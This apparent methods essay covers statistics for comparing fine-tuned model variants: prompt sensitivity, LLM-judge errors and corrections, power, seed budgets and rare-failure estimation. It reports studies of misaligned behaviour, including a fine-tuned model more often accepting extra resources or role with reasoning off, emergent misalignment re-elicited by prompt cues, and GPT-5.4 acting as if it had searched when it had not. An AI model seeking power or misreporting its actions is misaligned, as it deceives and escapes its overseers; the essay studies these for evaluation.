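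*Framing Matters* (2026) also uses paraphrases as a baseline. Describing a situation in value-laden language flipped models' decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but describing it more vividly flipped them no more often than paraphrasing. Value-laden language is arguably a legitimate reason for a different decision, so some of the 21-point difference may be a response to a relevant change in the prompt.

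Safety tests can look less stable. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), models answered five paraphrases of each request for information that could serve harmless or harmful ends. On average, 53% of the sets got only safe answers, 21% got only unsafe ones and 25% got a mixture. The mixed sets don't all show an effect of wording. If a model gave an unsafe answer 10% of the time however the request was phrased, five answers would be mixed with probability

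1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵ = 0.41.

In Larsen's tests, many harmful requests received more than one label even when the wording didn't change, so a flip rate needs a baseline measured by repeating identical prompts.

### How much of the variance comes from prompts

Three studies from 2026 split the variance in scores by source, and their estimates of the prompt's share range from about 3% to about half. Romanou and colleagues varied the prompts of eight standard tests with typos, extra punctuation, personas and paraphrases. For each model, they split the variance in correctness much as Wang did, into stable differences between questions and changes within a question, but they measured those changes across prompts instead of repeated answers. Changes within a question made up roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.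 They ran each prompt only once, so this share also includes any response noise, and they call it an upper bound.

On MMLU, which both studies used, *Hidden Measurement Error* attributes only 2.7% of the variance to prompts. Its four prompt wordings, which gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, were milder changes than typos and stray quotation marks. The 2.7% is also a share of the error in a score already averaged over wordings and repeated answers. Romanou and colleagues' figure describes single answers, so the two figures are estimates of different quantities.

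Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, an open-ended task. They used ten prompts, collected 100 answers for each pairing of model and prompt, and rated the ideas' originality with an automatic scorer. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, models for 41%, sampling for 11% and the interaction between model and prompt for 12%. Most of the prompts' share came from prompts meant to change the output, such as one telling the model that it was the most creative person in the world. Four minor changes, including a paraphrase and added spelling errors, gave about the same originality as the baseline. The prompts' share therefore depends heavily on which prompts researchers include.

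The 12% matters more than the 36% for comparing variants. It was enough to move Grok 4.1 from first in originality under the creative persona to as low as eleventh under other prompts. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although some of those models may have been too close to rank reliably under any prompt.

### Variants that differ only in some contexts

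Kaplan (2026) shows in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that two models fine-tuned from the same base may react differently to a change of prompt. Kaplan fine-tuned the same 9-billion-parameter model on 6,000 medical questions, once with correct answers throughout and once with subtly harmful answers to three quarters of them. Kaplan then tested whether each model would decline chances to expand its own resources or role, using 30 questions, each in six paraphrases.

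With step-by-step reasoning on, the model trained on harmful advice gave the desired answer 1.2 percentage points less often than the other model (interval −3.2 to +1.4). With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30.4 points less often. The weights, questions and scoring were the same in both tests. A developer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, could have declared the models equivalent, and an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would have found that they differed.

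Answer format can also matter. Kaplan cites work by Dickson on nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code, in which the rate of misaligned answers doubled when the prompt asked for a structured data format. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) summarises a related result from Dubiński and colleagues, who found that three methods of reducing misalignment worked under standard tests, but cues in the prompt could still bring back misaligned behaviour.

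One added sentence can separate models that otherwise look safe. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next one. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour raised its rate of unsafe choices by 98 percentage points, compared with 14 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Following an instruction isn't prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, but the result shows that similar behaviour under one prompt is weak evidence of similar behaviour under another.

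### Is the sensitivity only an artefact of scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Many older tests require an answer in an exact format, or compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options rather than scoring the text it writes. Changing the prompt can then lower the score even if the model's answers are just as good.

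Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. When they scored answers by comparing option probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the answers and judged their meaning, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A carefully written rule-based scorer for mathematics was about as stable as the judge, so the improvement came from recognising equivalent answers, which doesn't require a language model.

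Individual answers still changed in their own human check. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and correctness was the same under every template for only 73% of the questions. These changes barely affect an average when about as many answers become correct as become incorrect.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) also used a model to judge meaning and still found large effects. The study reworded 1,500 problems from three benchmarks and tested eight models at temperature zero. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of one set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% in every wording tried. The second figure counts a problem as failed if the model failed any one of its many rewordings, so it is not an average score under bad wording. The type of rewording also mattered. Adding blank space made 12% of previously correct answers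 wrong, while turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 49% wrong. Another model checked that the rewordings kept the same answer, but no human did, so some of the reworded problems may have been harder or unclear.

All the problems in both studies have a correct answer. For refusals or moral advice, a judge can't simply check for equivalence to a reference answer, so replacing a rigid scorer with a model may not bring the same stability. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions moved one model's measured rate of harmful answers from 13.3% to 37.5%. Scoring also can't easily explain Kaplan's result, because the same classifier scored the answers with reasoning on and off, and a second judge using a seven-point scale also found no shift with reasoning on at that dose. Hua and colleagues' argument is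 strongest for large swings in average scores on multiple-choice tests. It gives developers good reason to check the scorer first, but not to assume that open-ended behaviour is stable.

### Trained character and system prompt

A developer can also put a value specification in the system prompt, train on it, or do both. *Side Effects of Character Training* measures how much each contributes. The researchers took three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B that others had trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, and tested each one with a system prompt for each character. They scored the nine combinations with EigenBench, in which models judge which of two answers to a moral dilemma better fits a given constitution. EigenBench then converts these choices into chess-style ratings.

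| Constitution used for scoring | Share from training | Share from prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The shares come from

share from training = SS_train / (SS_train + SS_prompt),

where SS_train measures how far the average score for each trained character lies from the overall average, and SS_prompt does the same for the prompts. The formula leaves out the residual, which is whatever remains after adding the two effects together. If the three quantities were 60, 20 and 20, the published split would be 75% to 25%, and a fifth of the variation would have disappeared from view. With one score per combination, that residual contains both noise and the interaction between training and prompt.

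This omission affects the paper's main interpretation, that the loving character resists harmful prompts while a loving prompt can undo most of the misaligned character. That interpretation claims an interaction between character and prompt, which the individual scores could support but the percentages can't. The 95.2% describes scores on the loving constitution across all three trained characters, not the stability of the loving one. The percentages also depend on the choice of three very different characters. Two revisions of one value specification would differ much less, so the prompt's share would probably be larger.

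Prompting was also a poor predictor of the effects of training. Training on a constitution about mathematical thinking raised the model's rating on that constitution by 223 points, but putting the same text in the system prompt lowered it by 26. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a revised specification will have the same effect as putting it in the prompt.

### Crossing wordings with variants

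The most useful design tests both variants on the same items with every wording. The developer should choose the wordings before seeing any results, since selecting among them afterwards would bias the comparison. The developer also needs a rule for accepting a paraphrase. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), each rewrite had to keep the same subjects, setting, numbers and options, and could not add hazards or moral rules. Reviewers then judged separately whether it kept the meaning and the task's constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording.

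Wordings can vary in two ways, and they need different analyses. In Kaplan's test, each question had six paraphrases of its own, so a lucky phrase affects one question only. Resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, accounts for that variation, and adding questions reduces it. A shared template or system prompt affects every item at once. Its interaction with the variants adds

s_word² / W

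to the variance of the measured gap, where W is the number of wordings and s_word is the standard deviation of the true gap from one wording to another. More items cannot shrink this term.

In the invented example, s_word is about 3.1 points. Suppose the developer can collect 2,500 answers per variant. Asking 500 items five times each in one wording gives a standard error of 3.2 points for a claim about wordings in general, while asking them once in each of five wordings gives 1.7 points. The second figure is slightly higher than the 1.5 calculated earlier because it includes the noise from using the same 500 items throughout.

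Finding rare failures takes more prompt wordings than estimating an average gap. In Thakur and colleagues' experiments, one rewording revealed only 30% of the problems whose correctness changed under the full set of about 13 rewordings. Five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%.

If the developer has several training runs per specification, they should test every checkpoint on every wording. With only one run each, a wording might favour B's checkpoint only because of its training seed. The developer should not average across settings that change the task, such as whether reasoning is on or off. They can instead repeat the whole set of wordings under each setting and report the gap between the models for each one.

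## Errors made by automated judges

A judge that mislabels answers equally often for both variants makes the difference between them harder to detect. If it mislabels one variant's answers more often, it can create an apparent difference or hide a real one, and more data then makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### How judge errors enter the rate

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly unwanted answers that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the rate a developer sees:

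observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Suppose variants A and B truly misbehave 12% and 9% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% for both. The observed rates are 15.2% and 12.65%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.55, which is 3 × (0.90 − 0.05). The multiplier, sensitivity minus false-positive rate, is *Youden's J*. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. The false positives also add noise. Together with the smaller gap, this lowers the unpaired z-score on 500 items from 1.55 to 1.17. The gap is still in the right direction, and the developer can recover the lost precision by testing more items.

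Now suppose that both variants truly misbehave 10% of the time, but B hedges more, adding warnings and qualifications that the judge sometimes mistakes for unwanted behaviour. Sensitivity is 90% for both, while the false-positive rate is 5% for A and 8% for B:

- A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%
- B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2%

B looks 2.7 points worse, though the two misbehave equally often. More items make this false finding more significant, because they shrink the standard error and leave the 2.7 points where they were:

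| Items | Standard error of the gap | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 2.4 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 3.8 | 0.0001 |

More training runs don't help either. If specification B makes models hedge, every checkpoint trained on it will hedge, and a test that treats each run as one observation will confirm the gap.

The same error can hide an improvement. If B's true rate were 6.7%, its observed rate would be 13.5%, the same as A's. When misbehaviour is rare, most answers are acceptable, so false positives distort the comparison more than missed misbehaviour does. At a true rate of 10%, a one-point difference in the false-positive rate changes the observed gap by 0.9 points, while a one-point difference in sensitivity changes it by 0.1.

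### Hedging in the four-constitution experiment

Hedging distorted one result in Del Pinal and colleagues' test of ethical statements. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each reply as agreement, disagreement or ambiguous, and was instructed to use "ambiguous" for replies that hedged or avoided a clear position. The agreement rate is the share of all replies that clearly agreed, so a model that hedges more gets a lower rate.

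That is the main reason why the broadly trained subordinate model's agreement with deference to authority was only 33.3%. It explicitly disagreed on only 5% of the relevant items. The published percentages correspond to these counts out of 60:

| Model | Agreed | Disagreed | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 | 24 | 2 |
| Subordinate model | 20 | 3 | 37 |

Training moved 14 items from agreement to ambiguous and 21 from disagreement to ambiguous. The judge may have labelled all of these replies correctly. The misleading figure comes from reducing three labels (agreement, disagreement and ambiguous) to one rate.

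However, the 5% is weak evidence that the model is deferential. As Del Pinal and colleagues note, the model rarely disagreed explicitly with anything, and its disagreement rate for the other three outlooks was between 0% and 2%. Of its clear replies, 87% favoured deference, while 93% to 100% favoured the other outlooks. The model had learned to hedge, and its attitude to deference remains unclear. A developer can avoid this confusion by reporting agreement, disagreement and hedging separately.

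Hedging might improve the score on another test. The experiment's harmful-request judge was told to count warnings and general information without actionable detail as safe. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the judge's instructions as well as the variant's style.

A judge can also make unequal errors when a specification changes what counts as a good answer. Suppose specification B permits frank information about the risks of drugs and A does not. The developer can put B's definition in the judge's instructions, but the judge may keep applying its own. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the safety definition differed from the one they already held. Such a judge would produce more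 false positives for the variant with the less conventional specification.

### An audit with human labels

Chang and colleagues checked whether judge errors could explain their finding that models built on the same base fail on more of the same prompts. Such models write nearly identical answers, so a judge might misjudge two models' answers in the same way and make the models look more alike than they are.

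Two of the researchers each labelled the same 1,200 answers, three from each of four models for each of 100 prompts. Neither could see the judge's label, the model's identity or the other's label. Their agreement on whether an answer was a refusal had a *kappa* of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion before looking at the judge's labels.

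Two models' failures were more correlated when the models shared a base than when they came from different pretraining runs. The correlation was 0.156 higher using human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 higher using the judge's labels. The finding doesn't depend on the judge, because the interval for the human labels excludes zero. But the judge's estimate was 0.047 higher than the estimate from human labels, with an interval from −0.060 to 0.157, so the judge could have inflated the difference by as much as the entire human-labelled estimate.

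The judge's errors may also have masked a difference between two of the four models in the audit. The judge gave both a non-refusal rate of 49.3%, while the human labels gave 26.7% and 33.9%. The published figures imply that the judge mistook about 32% of the first model's refusals for compliance, and about 25% of the second's. A developer who had only the judge's labels would have had no reason to look for a difference. With fewer than 300 answers per model, though, chance could explain the seven-point gap in the human labels.

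Human labels are also imperfect. The two researchers disagreed 152 times over whether an answer was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 145 of those cases the same person chose refusal. That person had also registered the study's predictions, and the final labels matched that person's about twice as often as the other researcher's. The gap between the correlations was still positive with either person's labels alone (0.144 and 0.124). When comparing variants, labellers should agree in advance on a rule for borderline answers and should not know which variant produced each answer.

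### Correcting the rate

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the hedging example, this gives 0.085/0.85 = 10% for A and 0.082/0.82 = 10% for B, so the false gap disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels on the same sample of answers gives estimates of the judge's error rates.

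Those estimates are uncertain, and the interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Here p is the observed rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, f is the false-positive rate estimated from m₀ acceptable answers, and s is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ unwanted ones. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so a weak judge inflates all three terms. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw judge labels almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error canceled out.

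The correction makes the interval much wider. Suppose people label 200 of each variant's answers and find about 20 of each 200 unwanted. With another 500 answers per variant that only the judge labels, the corrected gap has a standard error of 4.1 points. Unlimited judge labels would reduce it only to 3.0 points, which the developer could get from the 400 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found none accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, they found that GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

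*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it for how the judge's labels differ between that sample and the remaining answers:

human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the remaining answers − judge's rate on the sample).

The weight λ minimises the variance. As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains, λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate falls back on the human labels. In the hedging example, the methods compare as follows, treating the two variants' errors as independent:

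| Method, with 200 human labels per variant | Standard error of the gap, 500 more judged answers | Standard error, unlimited judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Solving for the true rate | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 points | 2.1 points |

None of these would reliably detect a three-point difference. Ten times as many human labels would reduce the values in the last column to about 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 points.

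Lee and colleagues prefer the first correction because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if unwanted answers are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, as they might be in an old collection of difficult cases. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for its own method, which calibrates a judge's numerical scores against human labels. This method needs fewer labels than solving for the true rate, but is less robust when developers can't control which answers people label. A developer comparing two variants usually can control this. If it draws the labelled sample at random from each variant's test answers, Lee and colleagues' objection no longer applies, and prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

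### Why each variant needs its own labels

Human labels are expensive (about 16 times the cost of judge scores in *Causal Judge Evaluation*), so a developer might estimate the judge's error rates on variant A and reuse them for B. In the hedging example, this would give B a corrected rate of (0.162 − 0.05)/0.85, or 13.2%, and increase the false gap between A and B from 2.7 points to 3.2.

Fiedler found a more severe case with real models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind (interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's Youden's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the correction magnifies any mismatch in error rates by 1/J. Prediction-powered inference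 with separate labels got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value. No correction makes the comparison trustworthy when the judge is this inaccurate.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong warning against using the same error rates for both models, but doing so may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions, where the models were nearly tied, the interval included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

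Chang and colleagues corrected the rates of 150 models with factors that depended on the source of the prompt and were the same for every model. In an earlier audit of 15 models, a separate factor for each model would have been based on only 20 to 24 labelled answers. They found no significant difference in the judge's precision between pretraining datasets (p = 0.32), but they note that about 16 answers per dataset were too few to show that precision was the same across datasets.

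A regression can test whether a judge's errors differ between models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) predicts each score from who graded the answer, which model wrote it and the interaction between the two. The grader term measures whether the judge is stricter than human graders overall. The interaction measures whether the judge and human graders find different gaps between the models, which matters most to a developer comparing variants. Adding answer length as a predictor can show whether the judge favours longer answers. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they don't show how common such bias is.

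### Judging answers side by side

A developer can also show the judge both variants' answers to an item and ask which is better. The statistical case for this resembles the case for pairing. Two separate scores each contain noise, and subtracting one from the other doubles the noise variance. A direct comparison is more precise if

σ_comparison < √2 × σ_score,

where the two standard deviations describe the noise in a direct comparison and in a single score.

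Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, estimated the noise in separate scoring and in side-by-side judging for one judge, Qwen3-14B, on creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. They report 4.5 times less noise for side-by-side judging. This is weak evidence for the advantage of side-by-side judging, because the judge was poor at both tasks. Its separate scores explained only 0.3% of the variation in the expert ratings. The calculation puts the two kinds of noise on the same scale by dividing by the slope between scores and ratings. That slope was only 0.028, so the noise estimate for separate scoring is very large. In side-by-side judging, the judge picked the better text 55.1% of the time when the ratings differed by one point and 56.2% when they differed by four.

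Side-by-side judging also tends to produce winners when there is no clear difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored each answer in two sets separately. The sets' average scores differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was significant. When the same judges had to choose between answers, they still named winners, and they often reversed their choices on questions where the scores were almost equal. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that judges rarely called a tie when comparing equally good answers, although they often gave such answers identical scores separately. Irrelevant features also changed more verdicts in side-by-side judging than in separate scoring.

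According to research summarised in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), side-by-side judges favour answers in a particular position and are more easily swayed by length and tone, while separate scoring is more vulnerable to answers designed to fool the judge. Running every pair in both orders balances the position bias but doesn't correct for style. If B hedges in most of its answers, the judge's preference for or against hedging pushes most of the verdicts the same way. Fiedler notes that the formula for observed rates also applies to win rates, so win rates need human labels as much as separate scores do.

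A win rate also doesn't measure how often either variant misbehaves. B could win 55% of comparisons even if neither variant gave a harmful answer. Labelling each answer separately is therefore better for behaviours that either occur or don't, such as complying with a harmful request. Side-by-side judging suits qualities that vary by degree, such as warmth or tact, provided the judge can declare a tie and people check a sample of the pairs.

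## How many questions and training runs are needed

With rough figures for each source of error, a developer can estimate, before training any models, how small a difference a comparison could detect. The *power* of a study is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true difference is a given size. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that the study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

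Suppose variants A and B truly misbehave at rates of 12% and 9%. If each variant answers 500 items once, a test that ignores pairing has 34% power and the paired test in the running example has 46%, so both would miss the improvement more often than they would detect it. The minimum detectable difference is 5.4 points for the test that ignores pairing and 4.5 points for the paired test.

Neither the power of a design nor the p-value of a result shows whether a difference matters. With about 1.5 million items per variant, a developer would usually detect a difference of 0.1 points. That difference might be trivial if the behaviour is needless hedging, but serious if it is helping someone build a weapon. The developer should therefore plan for the smallest difference that would change its decision. The difference measured in a small pilot is a poor basis for this plan, because it is noisy and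 significant results from low-powered studies tend to exaggerate the true difference.

### How many items

Suppose the true gap is δ and the measured gap has a standard error SE. The result is significant if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 SE. Measured gaps follow a bell curve centred on δ, and 80% of that curve lies above the point 0.84 SE below its centre. For 80% power, δ must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) SE, or 2.80 SE. Without pairing, the squared standard error is the sum of the two variances divided by n, so

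n = 2.80² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / δ².

For 12% against 9%, this gives

2.80² × (0.1056 + 0.0819) / 0.03² ≈ 1,630 items per model.

Because δ is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many items.

Pairing replaces the sum in brackets with the paired variance, which was 0.1291 in the running example, so the requirement falls to about 1,120 items. Collecting ten answers per item reduces it to about 330, but each variant must then give 3,300 answers. This trade makes sense when good items are scarce. In an example from Miller, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten on a test with only 198 questions lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

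The paired calculation needs an estimate of how often the variants disagree, which a pilot can supply. Without a pilot, a developer can estimate power by simulation. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does this after the user sets the fraction of items on which shared difficulty links the two models' results. Chandrahas warns that this setting is a simplification and that the results are only indicative.

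### How many training runs

For a claim about recipes, the observations are training runs. If checkpoints from one recipe have true rates with a standard deviation of s_run, the normal approximation gives

R = 2 × 2.80² × s_run² / δ²

runs per specification. With s_run at 2 points and δ at 3 points, R is 6.97, or seven runs.

This calculation treats s_run as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs, which reduces power somewhat. Seven runs per specification would give a power of about 73%, and eight would give almost exactly 80%. Three runs, a common choice, would give a power of about 30% and a minimum detectable difference of about 6 points.

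All these figures assume that the developer measures each checkpoint's true rate perfectly. If each run answers the same 500 items once, with the noise assumed in the running example, the developer needs 12 runs per specification even under the normal approximation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the same formula to their Greek models, using a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a target of 90% power. They would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either number of runs.

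### A seed budget from speech recognition

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, used measured run-to-run variation to produce a table of requirements. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds and measured how much its error rate differed between groups of speakers. One measure, the normalised gap, is the worst group's word error rate minus the best group's, all divided by the overall rate. Another is the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's.

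If σ is the standard deviation across seeds, two runs that differ only in seed would give results more than 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 σ) apart just 5% of the time.

| Measure | σ | Single-run threshold (2.77σ) | Runs per configuration to detect 0.5 | Runs per configuration to detect 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalised gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 | 2 |
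| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 | 1 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 | 24 |

If two configurations truly differed by 0.30 in normalised gap, a comparison of single runs would exceed the threshold only about half the time, so the threshold should not be read as a minimum detectable difference. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be 2.80 × √2 σ, or about 0.43. Concluding that one run is enough also assumes that the developer already knows σ from other runs, since spread can't be estimated from a single run.

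More test data would not have removed the problem. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded the accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval from resampling recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219.

They warn that six runs make these requirements accurate only to an order of magnitude, and that 94 means "more than anyone will train". A rough calculation supports this. If the scores follow a bell curve, six runs are compatible with a true σ between 0.62 and 2.45 times the estimate. The number of runs depends on σ², so the requirement of 94 could be anywhere from about 37 to about 570, and the requirement of five could be from two to 30. The spread also changes with the training data. After training on 960 hours of speech instead of 460, the requirement of five runs fell to one. A developer should therefore not reuse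 σ from another project.

A developer can, however, combine estimates from its own recipes. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeated training with different seeds for five tokenizers, which divide text into pieces for a model, and averaged the five variances, giving more weight to those based on more runs. Three runs on each of five recipes would give ten degrees of freedom and a range for σ of 0.70 to 1.75 times the estimate, compared with 0.52 to 6.3 times for three runs of one recipe. Pooling assumes that the recipes are about equally variable, which a developer should check, because one recipe may occasionally fail when the others do not.

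### Dividing a fixed budget

Runs, items and answers all cost money, and the combined variance formula shows what each one buys. Suppose a training run costs $500, including a newly generated dataset. Writing and checking an item costs $2, and sampling and judging an answer costs 2 cents. With R runs per specification, N items and K answers per item from each run, the total cost in dollars is

2R × 500 + 2N + 2RNK × 0.02.

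The developer has $12,000. With s_run at 2 points and the other variances as in the running example, the variance of the measured difference, in squared percentage points, is

8/R + 140.5/N + 140.5/(RN) + 1,010/(RNK).

For any choice of R, the best number of answers per item is

K = √( (response variance / item variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of asking an old one again) ).

With nine runs per specification, the response variance is 1,010/9, or 112, and the item variance is 140.5 + 140.5/9, or 156. Asking an old item again means collecting 18 more answers, which costs $0.36. K is therefore √(112/156 × 2/0.36), which is 2. The training runs cost $9,000, and the remaining $3,000 pays for about 1,100 items. The same procedure gives these alternatives:

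| Runs per specification | Items | Answers per item per run | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,365 | 13 | 2.84 points | 8.0 points |
| 4 | 3,030 | 4 | 1.44 points | 4.0 points |
| 9 | 1,102 | 2 | 1.04 points | 2.9 points |
| 11 | 347 | 2 | 1.14 points | 3.2 points |

Nine runs give the lowest standard error. With 11, the developer has so little money left for items that the standard error rises. The last column uses the normal approximation, so a t-test would need somewhat larger differences. With only one run per specification, a t-test could not estimate the spread.

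The best number of answers per item depends on the relative cost of new items and extra answers. If new items were free to write, it would be better to use more items and ask each only once. In the nine-run design, the developer could also word the prompt differently for each item's two answers, which would capture some of the variation due to wording at almost no extra cost.

### Behaviours that almost never happen

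Suppose a variant gives 300 independent answers without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The developer can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. If n answers contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Comparing two rare rates takes far more data. To tell 0.1% from 0.2% with 80% power, the two-proportion formula gives

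2.80² × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 answers per model.

Even then, the developer would expect only about 23 failures from one model and 47 from the other.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours a lower failure rate over a higher one. A model is about 14 times as likely to pass 520 prompts without a failure if its true failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely to do so at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a clean result provides almost no evidence that a new specification has halved a rate of 0.1%. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks are adequate for common harms, but rare ones need tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If an attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, two independent failed attacks would be stronger evidence of safety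 than 520 clean prompts at these low rates.

Researchers can get more data by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next reply, and used the frequency of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The method also relies on future conversations resembling past ones, and a million conversations will probably not reveal a failure that happens once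 in ten million.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers by making failures more common and then correcting for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled k answers from this unsafe version and estimated the original model's rate for a given request as

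(1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge labels answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that answer under the original and unsafe versions. An answer that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often therefore counts for a hundredth as much. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500.

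The method requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge and an unsafe version that produces the same kinds of harm as the original. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models that do not reason before answering. Each estimate applies to only one wording of one request. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. To compare variants, a developer would need to average estimates for many requests and wordings, weighted by how often users send them.

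Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce that behaviour. In their tests of misuse, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, and the forecast depends heavily on which requests are in the top ten. Accuracy within a factor of ten may be enough to decide whether a risk needs attention, but it is too imprecise to detect a twofold difference between variants.

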